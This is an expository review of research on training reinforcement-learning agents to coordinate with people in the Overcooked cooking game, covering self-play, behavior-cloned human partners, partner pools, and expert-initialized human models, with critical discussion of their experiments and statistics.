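# Training AI partners from recorded human play and models of human bias in Overcooked

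## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that works well from the start with a partner it has never trained with, usually a person. An agent can need a billion steps of practice, and people are slow and expensive to practise with, so researchers use simulated partners instead. The easiest simulated partner to obtain is another copy of the agent. Training of roughly this kind produced programs that beat human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, but it produces poor teammates.

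### Two cooks and a pot

Much of the work on this problem uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a grid and make onion soup. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front, which does things such as picking up an onion or filling a pot. A pot needs three onions and then 20 steps of cooking. One of the cooks then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, which adds 20 points to their shared score. A standard test game lasts 400 steps, about a minute, and a score of 200 means ten soups.

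The kitchen layout determines what the cooks have to coordinate. Cramped Room is a tiny shared space where they bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate room and could make soup alone, but one room is close to the serving counter and far from the ingredients, and the other is the reverse, so a good team splits the work. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes on one side of a counter and the pots and serving area on the other, so neither cook can serve anything without help. In Counter Circuit, a cook can carry onions around a long loop, but a pair does better by passing them across the counter in the middle.

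### Learning against a fixed partner

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward, which in Overcooked means points for soup. Many of the Overcooked experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making the actions that did better than expected more likely. It clips the training objective to remove any gain from moving an action's probability far from its old value in one update.

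With two cooks, the reward depends on both policies. Write $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ for the expected total reward when the agent plays $\pi_A$ and its partner plays $\pi_H$. If the partner's policy never changes, the agent can treat the partner as part of the kitchen. Suppose the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ when the agent does $a$ and the partner does $b$. Averaging over what the partner might do gives

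$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_H(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

which is an ordinary one-player problem. The partner has become a kind of moving furniture, and PPO can learn to work around it. The policy that earns the most in this one-player problem is the best response to $\pi_H$.

Self-play replaces the fixed partner with a copy of the agent and maximizes $J(\pi, \pi)$. The partner therefore improves exactly as fast as the agent and ends up with the same habits. The agent gets very good at playing with a skilled partner who does what the agent would do.

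### When a partner's mistake helps, and when it hurts

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why training an agent with copies of itself worked for Go but fails in Overcooked. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the game gives a score.

The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent wins, the human loses. The agent reasons that if it goes left, the human will make the reply that is worst for the agent. It therefore goes right, where the human's best reply still leaves it 3. The human then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. Planning for a perfect opponent guarantees the agent at least 3, and any mistake by the human can only increase that payoff.

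In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it assumes the human will reply well, which would give both players 8. The human makes the wrong reply and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Assuming that the other player would play perfectly protected the agent in the first game, but here it leads the agent to the branch where a human mistake does the most harm.

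The risk of going left depends on how often the human errs. If the human errs with probability $p$, going left is worth $8 - 7p$ on average. If going right were always worth 5, going left would be better only when $p$ was below $3/7$. The agent can't learn the human's $p$ from self-play, because its training partner is as practised as it is and almost never errs.

In Overcooked, one pot may hold a finished soup while another still needs an onion. If the agent is better placed to serve and the human to fetch the onion, an agent that assumes ideal play goes to get a dish. But if the human was also on the way to get a dish, both end up holding one and neither has fetched the onion.

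### Habits, and kitchens the agent has never seen

A cooperative game often has many equally good solutions, and self-play settles on one of them arbitrarily. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot talk earn a reward of 1 if they pick the same one of several interchangeable levers. A self-play agent learns to pick one lever and always matches its own copy. But if there are ten levers and each training run settles on one at random, two agents from separate runs match only one time in ten. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) identified these arbitrary agreements, called conventions, as the reason self-play agents do badly with new partners.

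Carroll and colleagues saw many such habits in Overcooked. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they expected players to move in one direction during any given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. People learn to steer around these quirks during a game, which partly hides the problem. Even so, self-play agents scored lower with real people than agents trained with a model of a person, both in that study and in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021).

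Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that conventions are mostly not the cause of this failure in the original Overcooked. Their counterexample to the lever game is a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of $N$ buttons, which lights a bulb. Whichever button she pressed, Bob can work out the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so they don't need to agree on a convention. Yet a Bob who trained by self-play fails with a new Alice, because he has only seen the bulbs that go with his old partner's favourite buttons. If he trains instead with an Alice who presses buttons at random, he gets a perfect score with everyone.

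To find out which problem Overcooked has, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per layout and paired them with each other. They then trained ten more with one change. At intervals, they had all the agents play in every pairing, saved every tenth state, and started the next self-play games from those states. This got the agents used to odd situations, but they couldn't form shared conventions because they never trained with each other.

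| Layout | Self-play: with own copy | Self-play: with another agent | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination the change nearly removes the gap, and in Counter Circuit it removes more than half. In Coordination Ring, the layout where the cooks have to agree on a direction, scores with other agents doubled, but a gap of 71 points remains. The saved states came from the same agents that later met in the test. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity with a partner's situations helps a lot, but it doesn't show how to make an agent familiar with the situations a person will create.

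The top two rows also deserve some suspicion. Strangers do as well as copies there, but that doesn't show that these layouts are solved, because ten agents that all learned by self-play can share a weakness that testing them on each other will not reveal. When Gessler and colleagues themselves played Cramped Room with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, leaving plates on several counters was enough to make the agents stall in corners or pick up and put down the same onion.

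Carroll and colleagues doubted in 2019 that unfamiliar states were the full explanation, partly because of a planning program they had tested. The planner computes a new near-optimal joint plan after every step, so no state is unfamiliar to it. Its score still dropped sharply with a simulated human, apparently in large part because it assumed perfect movement from a partner that was much slower. They could run it on only two layouts, but the test does separate the effect of wrong expectations from that of unfamiliar states. I read the two results together as suggesting that both problems lower scores and need different remedies. Training with any sufficiently varied set of partners should help with unfamiliar states, but correcting the expectations requires knowing something about people.

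Greater capability alone does not solve the problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write Overcooked policies as computer programs and revise them after trial games. They used OvercookedV2, a harder version designed by Gessler and colleagues, in which a cook sees only part of the kitchen and may not know the recipe. When told to maximize the self-play score, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher with themselves, but whose scores dropped more when paired with programs from other runs. When told to work well with independently written partners, stronger models did better at that, although their only feedback still came from self-play. On one layout, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 211 points when paired across runs, compared with 40 for ordinary self-play agents. These results show that much depends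 on the objective, but they do not show how such policies would do with a person, because the partners were other programs.

### Guessing what people are like

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write the objective down. Let $P_H$ be the distribution of policies that real people play: some fast, some slow, some fond of the left-hand pot. The agent should maximize its expected reward with a person drawn from it,

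$$\max_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim P_H}\big[J(\pi_A, \pi_H)\big].$$

Nobody knows $P_H$, so every method trains against a guess $\hat{P}_H$, and the methods differ mainly in that guess. Self-play uses the crudest guess, which puts all the probability on the agent's own current policy.

One alternative is to predict how people will play from recordings, as Carroll and colleagues did when they trained an agent with a policy that copies recorded players. Another is to assume in advance how people go wrong. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) starts from an assumed distribution over human policies, and Yu and colleagues give simulated partners private goals. A third approach combines the two. In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), Yang, Carroll and Dragan assume that people's play is closer to optimal than to random, then use recordings to correct that assumption.

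When the guess covers several kinds of partner, the agent no longer knows which one it has, so the current state of the kitchen does not tell it everything it needs. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend a policy that also takes in what has happened so far in the game, from which the agent can work out whom it is playing with.

### Partner pools without human data

Two methods make their guess without any recordings, and later experiments use them as the standard to beat.

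Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), from Strouse and colleagues, starts with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting point but can settle on different conventions. It keeps three snapshots of each agent, for a total of 96 partners: the untrained beginner, the version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished expert. A new agent, the cooperator, then learns a best response to the whole pool by playing with randomly chosen partners. The partners' policies stay frozen, so the cooperator has to adapt to them.

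The cooperator did much better when its training pool included the snapshots. With a simulated human cloned from recordings, its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the pool included snapshots and 4.7 when it held only experts. With an untrained partner, removing the snapshots cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Adding more agents to the pool helped up to about 32 and little after that.

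Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, tries to get more variety out of fewer agents. It trains a pool of five, again with snapshots, and pays each agent a bonus for doing what the pool as a whole seldom does. If $\bar\pi$ is the average of the five policies, the agent's reward at each step becomes

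$$R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The cooperator then trains with the pool but meets the partners it scores worst with more often. Otherwise it could raise its average by getting even better with the easy ones.

Zhao and colleagues report that MEP beat FCP on all five layouts when paired with a simulated human. However, they gave FCP a pool of ten agents, while Strouse and colleagues found that the gains from a larger pool level off at 32, so the comparison puts FCP at somewhat of a disadvantage.

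The bonus rewards high entropy in the average policy $\bar\pi$, which means spreading its choices widely, but five cooks with firm, different habits can produce the same average as five who press keys at random. With six actions, the entropy cannot exceed $\ln 6$, about 1.792. In Counter Circuit, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 with the largest bonus they tried, so the pool's average policy was then almost uniformly random. Their argument that MEP should work with people depends on the pool containing at least one policy close to the person's own, which the bonus does not specifically encourage.

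## Training against a cloned human player

If self-play fails because the agent only plays with itself, an obvious fix is to train it with a partner that plays like a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked together, trained a small neural network to copy them, and used PPO to learn a best response to the copy. They kept the human model crude on purpose, reasoning that if an agent trained with a naive model beat self-play, better models should help even more.

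### From recorded games to a clone

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they played in pairs through a web page. A full game lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. Carroll and colleagues threw out games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. (One person alone earns nothing in Forced Coordination, so they must have set the minimum for that layout in some other way.) That left 76 games, less than four hours of play across all five layouts.

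| Layout | Games kept | Approximate minimum score | Two clones together, compared with an average human pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | mostly similar |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | mostly similar |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | mostly similar |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | much lower |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | much lower |

They split each layout's games at random into two halves and trained a separate model on each half. The agent trains with one model, the clone. The other model, the human proxy, stands in for a new person when they test the agent. Each model learned from about eight games, or 25 minutes of two people playing, except in Forced Coordination, where each learned from about six games.

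Both models come from behavior cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. The network receives a description $\phi(s)$ of the current state and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid \phi(s_i)\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the action a recorded player took in state $s_i$. The loss is large when the network gave a low probability to what the person did.

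The description $\phi(s)$ is a list of 64 numbers that Carroll and colleagues designed by hand to help the clone generalize from so few games. It gives the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the serving counter, the dispensers, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking. It also gives the player's own position, the direction the player is facing, and whether there is an empty counter next to the player. The list does not record what happened earlier in the game. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units. Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, a more elaborate way of copying behavior, but it did worse in early trials.

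The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. They trained five versions of each model and picked one by hand, looking for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone. A clone usually plays a little worse than the person it copies, so this made the test more like playing with a real person.

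### Why the agent starts in self-play

Because the clone never changes, PPO can treat it as part of the environment. The agent takes the whole grid as input instead of the 64 numbers. It also gets small bonuses for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish while soup is cooking. These bonuses speed up learning and shrink to zero during training.

Training this way did not work at first on most layouts. Both cooks receive every reward, so the agent earns 20 points for a soup that the clone made alone. Agents paired with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well and left the clone to earn the points. An untrained agent mostly gets in the way, so the quickest early improvement was probably to keep clear of the clone. Keeping clear is a local optimum because no small change to the policy earns more, even though a very different policy would.

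In self-play a lazy pair earns nothing, so Carroll and colleagues trained the agent that way first and then phased in the clone. If $\lambda$ is the share of training in which the agent plays with itself, it is roughly maximizing

$$\lambda\, J(\pi, \pi) + (1-\lambda)\, J(\pi, \pi_{BC}),$$

where $\pi_{BC}$ is the clone. The share $\lambda$ starts at 1, later falls in a straight line to 0, and stays there for the rest of training. This gradual change is called annealing. In Cramped Room the fall ran from step 500,000 to step 3 million, and in Asymmetric Advantages from 1 million to 7 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play, because the clone cannot serve a soup there unless the agent does its part. The finished agent is called PPO-BC.

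### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues paired PPO-BC with the human proxy and compared it with three other teammates: a self-play agent, the clone itself, and an agent from population-based training (PBT). In PBT, three agents practise with each other, and an altered copy of the best one periodically replaces the worst.

The self-play and PBT agents scored very well when paired with agents of their own type. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled even to match the clone. PPO-BC did better than both with the proxy, and the clone tended to score between PPO-BC and the other two.

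Some of the drop in the self-play agent's score was unavoidable, because the proxy is a weaker cook than the agent's own copy. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another PPO agent directly with the proxy. They call its score the "gold standard", since it shows roughly what an agent could earn if it knew its partner exactly. Write $H$ for the proxy, $\pi_{SP}$ for the self-play agent and $\pi^*_H$ for the gold-standard agent. The drop then splits into two parts:

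$$J(\pi_{SP},\pi_{SP}) - J(\pi_{SP},H) = \underbrace{J(\pi_{SP},\pi_{SP}) - J(\pi^*_H,H)}_{\text{the partner is weaker}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*_H,H) - J(\pi_{SP},H)}_{\text{the agent does not suit its partner}}$$

A large part of the drop was due to poor fit, so the proxy's weakness does not explain all of it. PPO-BC recovered much of that part. The remaining gap between PPO-BC and the gold standard came from training with a slightly wrong model. This split is approximate because it assumes that PPO finds close to the best policy each time. In one of the two rooms of Asymmetric Advantages, a team with the proxy beat the agents' own team, apparently because PPO had trouble learning the proxy's job.

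This test favors PPO-BC because the clone and the proxy are trained on play from the same pool of players and share a network design, a list of features and a rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

They also built a planner that searches for the best sequence of moves given a model of its partner, instead of assuming the partner is ideal. The search took so much computation that they ran it for only 100 steps at a time and made every policy always choose its most probable action. The planner did well when its model was the proxy it played with. When it used the clone as its model but played with the proxy, it scored little or nothing, because the two cooks got stuck in loops that often lasted for the rest of the game. For example, the planner might wait for its partner to step aside, and the partner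 might not move. The kitchen would then be unchanged, and since neither cook varies its choices, both would do the same thing again.

PPO-BC learned from the same clone but did not collapse in this way. Its training partner chose actions with some randomness, so PPO-BC had practice with a partner that did not always take the most likely action.

### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants on Mechanical Turk to test the agents with real people. Each person played with only one kind of agent (self-play, PBT or PPO-BC) and played all five layouts in the same order.

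PPO-BC scored higher than self-play and PBT on three layouts and about as high as the better of them on the remaining two. An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three agents' scores (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, PPO-BC scored higher than both self-play (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01).

The results varied with the layout, and Carroll and colleagues offer an explanation that they label as speculation:

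- In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the clone was good and PPO trained well. PPO-BC did better with people than the other agents did, and better than two people playing together.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, the same was true in one of the two rooms. In the other, PPO trained poorly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner, even though it had started in self-play.
- In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of a person, so PPO-BC had learned to expect the wrong things and had less of an advantage.

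Carroll and colleagues did not test the clone itself as a teammate for people. But a clone rarely outplays the people it copies, so an agent that did better than human pairs would probably have beaten the clone too.

The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play and PBT agents would only carry soup to the counter by one route, even when someone was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved. The proxy can't adapt like this, so testing with it understates how well rigid agents do with a person who has had a minute to get used to them.

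PPO-BC needed less of this accommodation. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used whichever pot made sense at the time. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to go whichever way the person was going.

The statistics should be treated with some caution. The second number in F(2,224) is far larger than the number of participants, so the analysis counted games rather than people, although one person's games are likely to resemble each other. Before the main analysis, Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 of the 300 games that 60 people would have played. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail.

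Analyzing cooperative players separately is reasonable, but a person who gives up on a frustrating agent may also look uncooperative, and a robust teammate should be able to handle odd behavior. With the uncooperative games included, the result was F(2,250) = 4.10. (The paper prints p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018.) PPO-BC still beat PBT, but its difference from self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06).

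The agents in the study also differed somewhat from those in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the study and updated the simulated results, but did not test the new agents with people.

The evidence that training with a clone helped is decent but not overwhelming. The effect appeared even though each clone was trained on only 25 minutes of recordings, and the baselines were the methods people would have used in 2019. Stronger baselines came later, including FCP, whose designers compared it with an agent trained on a human model.

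### What the clone gets wrong

Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, found that 58% of the recorded actions were "do nothing". They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step. As a result, the clones spend most of their time standing in one place. The training loss does little to discourage this, because a clone that never moved, and so never made a soup, would still match the recorded player's action 58% of the time.

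The rule for stuck clones gets them moving without fixing the reason they get stuck, and it also prevents them from pausing as people do. At about 400 steps a minute, three steps last less than half a second. People often pause for that long, but a clone that does so has to make a random move. Carroll and colleagues saw no significant effect on the clone's behavior beyond getting it unstuck. Some later researchers, including Mahlau and colleagues, removed the "do nothing" action from the clone. Scores reported with "the human proxy" in two papers can therefore come from partners that behave quite differently.

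Another problem is that a clone is only reliable in states like the ones in its recordings. In an unfamiliar state it makes mistakes, which lead to even less familiar states and more mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it searches for whatever earns reward with this particular partner. Suppose the clone happens to hurry to the serving counter whenever the agent stands in a corner where no recorded player stood. An agent trained with PPO will learn to stand in that corner, which would confuse a real person.

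Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the current agent from time to time and retraining the clone on those games, so it learns how people respond to this agent. Later methods start the clone from near-optimal play or penalize the agent for straying from human play.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, also point out that an agent trained with a single clone to represent all human players has no incentive to cope with differences between people. No one had played enough for them to train one clone per person, so they trained 20 clones on the same games, each from a different random starting point, and had the agent practise with all of them.

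The researchers judged the agents by their average score with a set of simulated partners and by tests modelled on programmers' unit tests. Each test puts the agent in a situation with an obvious right response. For example, if the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over its jobs. The researchers had first tried testing with people, but people differed so much that they would have needed a huge sample to detect differences between agents.

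Agents trained with 20 clones had higher average scores and did better on the tests than agents trained with one. This is a little surprising, since the extra clones add no new information about people. One reason is probably that the clones act alike in states that the recordings cover and differently elsewhere, so the agent can't rely on one clone's quirks. Still, none of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained, with or without clones, passed more than 65% of the tests.

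The clone also cannot learn during a game. It acts the same way in a given state no matter how often the agent has blocked its path, so PPO-BC never trains with a partner that adjusts to it. People do adjust, and an agent could take advantage of that by being predictable or showing early which jobs it intends to do. Training with a fixed clone gives the agent no incentive to learn either behaviour.

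### How much of human play the clones cover

Yu and colleagues compared the clones with the original recordings on three layouts. For each game, they plotted the share of the onions a player put into pots against the share of the soups that player delivered. A player who only delivers soup appears in one corner of the plot, and a player who only fills pots appears in another. The human games spread into regions that the clones' games never reached.

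The way a clone learns would produce this kind of narrowing. For example, if one player delivers all ten soups in half the recorded games and none in the other half, a clone without memory learns both habits from similar states. In the extreme case, it has a 50% chance of delivering each soup, so it usually delivers about five. The chance that it delivers all ten or none, as every person in this example does, is 2 in 1,024. Real clones should do better, because a player's position gives some clue to their job. But a clone can still match the average frequency of each action while playing in a way that few people do.

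The plot compares only two quantities, and by eye, so it shows a gap but not its size. Other evidence suggests that the gap matters for testing. In Counter Circuit, two of the training methods that Yu and colleagues compared scored within five points of each other when paired with the clones, but about 20 points apart, or one soup per game, when paired with real people. Similar scores with a cloned partner are therefore weak evidence that two agents are equally good with people.

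### Does the clone help because it is human, or because it is noisy?

A clone is more erratic than a self-play agent. It pauses, wanders and takes random actions when stuck, which leads the agent training with it into states it would never see in self-play. Carroll and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely, for two reasons, that this was the whole benefit and that any sufficiently clumsy partner would have worked as well.

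Their first reason was that PBT should also produce agents that can handle more situations, yet the PBT agents did badly with people. This is weak evidence because the population had only three agents, which all trained with each other and so could settle on shared habits. FCP later used a far more varied pool, also without human data.

The other reason was that the planner assuming an ideal partner did badly with the proxy, even though no state was unfamiliar to it. But the planner that used the clone as its model also did badly, and only the planner with an exact copy of its partner did well. So the planning experiment supports the claim that knowing your partner helps, but not the claim that a rough clone is enough.

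Carroll and colleagues did not run the most direct check, which would be to train one agent with the clone and another with a partner that makes mistakes just as often but not human-like ones, and then have both agents play with people.

Some later findings favor the noise explanation. Gessler and colleagues varied the starting states in self-play, which raised scores between partners that had not trained together, without any human data. And PPO-BC, which had trained with the human clone, was among the 2019 agents that stalled when there were plates on the counters.

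Knott and colleagues also varied the starting states, but took them from recorded human games and used them while training agents with human models. The agents handled odd situations better, passing more of the tests, but their average score with simulated partners stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with hand-built models of human planning. This suggests that unfamiliarity with states was not what limited their ordinary scores, at least once they had a human-like partner to train with. Knott and colleagues also doubted that a varied pool of random partners would be enough, because they thought it would have to be extremely large to produce an agent that works well with people.

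Noise works much better when it has some structure. Mahlau and colleagues trained an agent, Albatross, with simulated partners that choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\tau u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the payoff the partner expects from the action. At $\tau = 0$ the partner acts at random, and at $\tau = 10$ it nearly always picks the best action. In between, the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often the partner makes it. Albatross trains with partners across this whole range and, during a game, estimates $\tau$ from its partner's actions. It used no human recordings, yet with a cloned human partner it outscored FCP, MEP and the other methods in the comparison on every layout except Forced Coordination.

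This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with a clone by preparing for imperfect partners in general, but it doesn't settle what works with people. Mahlau and colleagues did not compare Albatross with PPO-BC. They tested it with a clone that could not stand still and moved at random when stuck, behavior that suits a method designed for noisy partners.

In a test that points the other way, they fixed Albatross's estimate of $\tau$ far too high, so that it treated the clone as a near-perfect cook. Its score dropped on every layout except Forced Coordination, even though the network and its training were unchanged. This suggests that expectations about the partner matter in addition to experience of many states. The test doesn't fully separate the two, because during training Albatross had rarely met a clumsy partner's messes while its estimate of $\tau$ was high.

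In 2019 Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent by self-play on arbitrary layouts, so that it would have to learn general habits instead of tricks that work in one kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a very similar experiment, in which one agent learns by self-play across automatically generated kitchens, with about $10^{17}$ possible layouts. In tests with people, this agent got a higher cooperation score than agents from population-based training, and participants rated it above the leading methods. This is the strongest support so far for the view that an agent can learn to cooperate with people by seeing enough different situations. However, population-based training does not use human data either, so the comparison does not show what training with a cloned human player would have added.

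*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with a pool of partners that have distinct conventions. Its agent beat existing methods when paired with cloned players on the five original layouts and with people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agent benefits from training with the partners in its pool, so even without human recordings, the choice of partners seems to matter as well as the choice of kitchens.

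## Building a better human model from few recordings

A clone that starts from random weights has to learn everything about Overcooked from its recordings, including basics such as how to walk around a counter and that onions go in pots. These basics aren't specific to people, and a self-play agent learns them without human data. Yang and colleagues therefore start with a trained self-play agent, which they call the optimal behavior prior, and turn it into a human model. That model only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from an expert.

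### Starting from an expert

The first stage is self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Each is a 7-by-5 grid with the walls, pots and dispensers in different places. The agent trains on about 1.5 million of the roughly $10^{13}$ possible layouts. It then scores as well on the test layouts as agents trained only on those layouts.

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues copy the agent's weights into the human model and continue training it with ordinary behavior cloning. They also try freezing every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn the state of the kitchen into 64 numbers, and the last layer turns those into probabilities for the six actions, so the human data can change only about 400 weights.

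Carroll and colleagues trained their clones using a hand-designed list of features, but it would be hard to write a list that suits trillions of kitchens. Yang and colleagues instead give the network the full grid, with 26 numbers for each of the 35 tiles. This makes cloning from scratch much harder, because the network has to learn which of those 910 numbers matter.

The method assumes that people play more like an expert than like someone pressing keys at random. An untrained network gives every action a similar probability, so ordinary cloning in effect starts from a random player. Yang and colleagues expect their method to help even when people play quite badly, because making a good cook worse should take less data than teaching a random player to cook. The assumption looks weakest where people use a different strategy from the expert, because the model then has to unlearn the expert's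 strategy as well as learn theirs.

### Why starting weights act as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what you believe before you see the data, and the final estimate is a compromise between the two. Training a network from chosen weights can produce a similar compromise if the training stops early. Take a model with a single weight that starts at $\theta$, and suppose the data favor the value $\phi^*$. If each training step closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap, the weight after $k$ steps is

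$$\phi_k = \phi^* + (1-\eta)^k\,(\theta - \phi^*).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, about 35% of the original gap remains after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows that for linear regression, stopping after $k$ steps gives exactly the same answer as a Bayesian estimate with a bell-shaped prior centered on the starting weights. The prior gets weaker as $k$ grows. For neural networks, the match is only approximate.

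Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object to calling such a starting point a prior, because it doesn't change what the training minimizes and enough further training can erase it. When they trained some carefully initialized language networks for longer than the original researchers had, the networks got worse at predicting new strings. Yang and colleagues stop training as soon as the loss on held-out games starts to rise, so their clones keep some of what they got from the expert. How much they keep depends on the stopping rule, and nobody chose that amount on purpose. Freezing the early layers preserves part of the starting point more reliably, since further training can't change those layers.

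### A simulated person in forty kitchens

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person, which let them compare each human model with the exact player it was supposed to copy. At every timestep, the simulated person picks the most pressing job and plans a route to it, then takes the first step half the time and waits the other half. The waiting rate comes from fitting the simulation to recordings of real players.

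The simulated person played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 random layouts. Twenty games were for training and the other 20 for deciding when to stop training. The 20 training games contain 16,000 actions, counting both cooks, and would take two people about 20 minutes to play. This is less play than each of the 2019 clones learned from, and it is spread over 20 layouts instead of one. An appendix instead gives the training data as 32,000 actions, which matches all 40 games.

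The five test layouts range from the easiest in the distribution to the hardest, judged by how much a self-play pair can score there. In the easy ones the cooks can work in separate areas, while in the hard ones they have to get past each other in narrow passages. Yang and colleagues paired each human model with a copy of itself:

| Human model | Prediction loss on test layouts | Score with its own copy |
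|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1.60 | zero on all five layouts |
| Clone started from the expert | 1.70 | much closer to the simulated person's |
| Same, with early layers frozen | 1.61 | similar, and better on the harder layouts |
| Self-play agent, no recordings | far higher | far above the simulated person's |

The plain clones began some of the right jobs but always got stuck before delivering a soup. The self-play agent was also a poor human model, because it cooked too well and never waited.

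### Predicting well without being able to cook

Surprisingly, the plain clone predicts at least as well as the others. Yang and colleagues traced this to waiting, which they put at about 55% of human actions. The plain clone got its low loss mostly by giving "wait" too high a probability.

Suppose a person waits in 55% of steps. Model A ignores the kitchen and always gives waiting a probability of 55% and each of the other five actions 9%. Model B can cook. It gives waiting 50%, its preferred next move 46%, and each of the remaining four actions 1%. When the person does act, they make B's preferred move 60% of the time and otherwise do something else sensible, such as fetching a dish first. The average losses are

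$$\begin{aligned}
L_A &= 0.55(-\ln 0.55) + 0.45(-\ln 0.09) \approx 1.41,\\
L_B &= 0.55(-\ln 0.50) + 0.45\big[0.6(-\ln 0.46) + 0.4(-\ln 0.01)\big] \approx 1.42.
\end{aligned}$$

Model A predicts slightly better, but whenever it acts it picks one of five actions at random, so it is unlikely to get even one onion into a pot. Model B makes a useful move almost every time it acts. The loss doesn't reflect this difference because it heavily penalizes B for being confident when the person chose a different, equally good move.

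The simulated person waits at least half the time, so a fixed rule that gives waiting 50% and every other action 10% would have a loss of at most 1.50 (assuming natural logarithms, which are standard). All three clones in the table had higher losses than that on the new layouts, so their losses are no evidence that they had learned which moves this person makes in an unfamiliar kitchen. The initialized clones learned to cook through self-play, and the recordings may have mainly added the waiting. Yang and colleagues did not include a self-play agent that waits with 50% probability at each step, which would have been a useful comparison because it needs only one number from the recordings.

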